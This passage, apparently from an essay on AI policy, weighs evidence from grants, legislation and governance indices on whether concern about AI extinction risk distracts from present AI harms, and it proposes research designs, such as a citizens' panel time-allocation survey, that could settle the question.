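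These grants count against the prediction that money for such work would quickly disappear, but a few grants are a small sample. Foundations can take months to decide, so they may have planned some of these grants before the spring of 2023. The data also don't show how fast funding for work on extinction was growing, or what donors to both causes would otherwise have done. Public opinion may influence government spending. *Credible Threat* found that people who saw the pandemic or climate change as a greater threat were more likely to support public money for research to reduce it. This finding is only a correlation, but if concern about AI's present harms remains high, support for spending to reduce them may too.

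Legislators kept working on present harms after the risk of extinction became news. Between June and November 2023, members of Congress from both parties introduced bills on privacy, workers' rights, deepfakes and election interference, among other subjects. Introducing a bill is easy, though, and is a poor guide to which bills get hearings and votes. Concern about catastrophe also had some influence, because the Center for AI Safety, which organised the 2023 statement, helped draft the California bill that Newsom vetoed the following year.

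More recent evidence about governments is mixed. The *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026) finds that safety and security is one of the fastest-growing areas of AI governance, while governments still do too little about surveillance, discrimination and intimidation. "Safety" here mostly means making systems reliable and secure against failure or misuse, which has little to do with superintelligence, so the finding is weaker support for the critics' prediction than it first appears. Governments may also be reluctant to restrict surveillance because they often use it themselves.

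### What would settle the matter

The distraction hypothesis is weakest as a claim about what individuals think. It is more plausible for political agendas, where time is limited and the 2023 summit devoted most of its discussions of risk to future risks. The available figures on budgets and laws don't show an overall loss of attention to present harms, but they are too crude to reveal a moderate one.

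To tell whether talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms, researchers would need to know what would have happened without it. They could ask legislative staff which hearings they dropped to make room for one on superintelligence, or compare the later grants of foundations that took up the subject with those of similar foundations that did not. They could also track whether individual journalists who write more about superintelligence write less about present harms, such as wrongful arrests, or less about other topics, such as new phones.

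The organiser of a citizens' panel on the singularity could collect some of this evidence cheaply. Before and after the panel, she could ask members and a control group to divide 100 hours of a parliament's time between AI's present harms, a possible singularity and subjects unrelated to AI. A fixed total, unlike separate ratings, would show which subjects lost time when others gained it. Asking again six months later would show whether any change had lasted.
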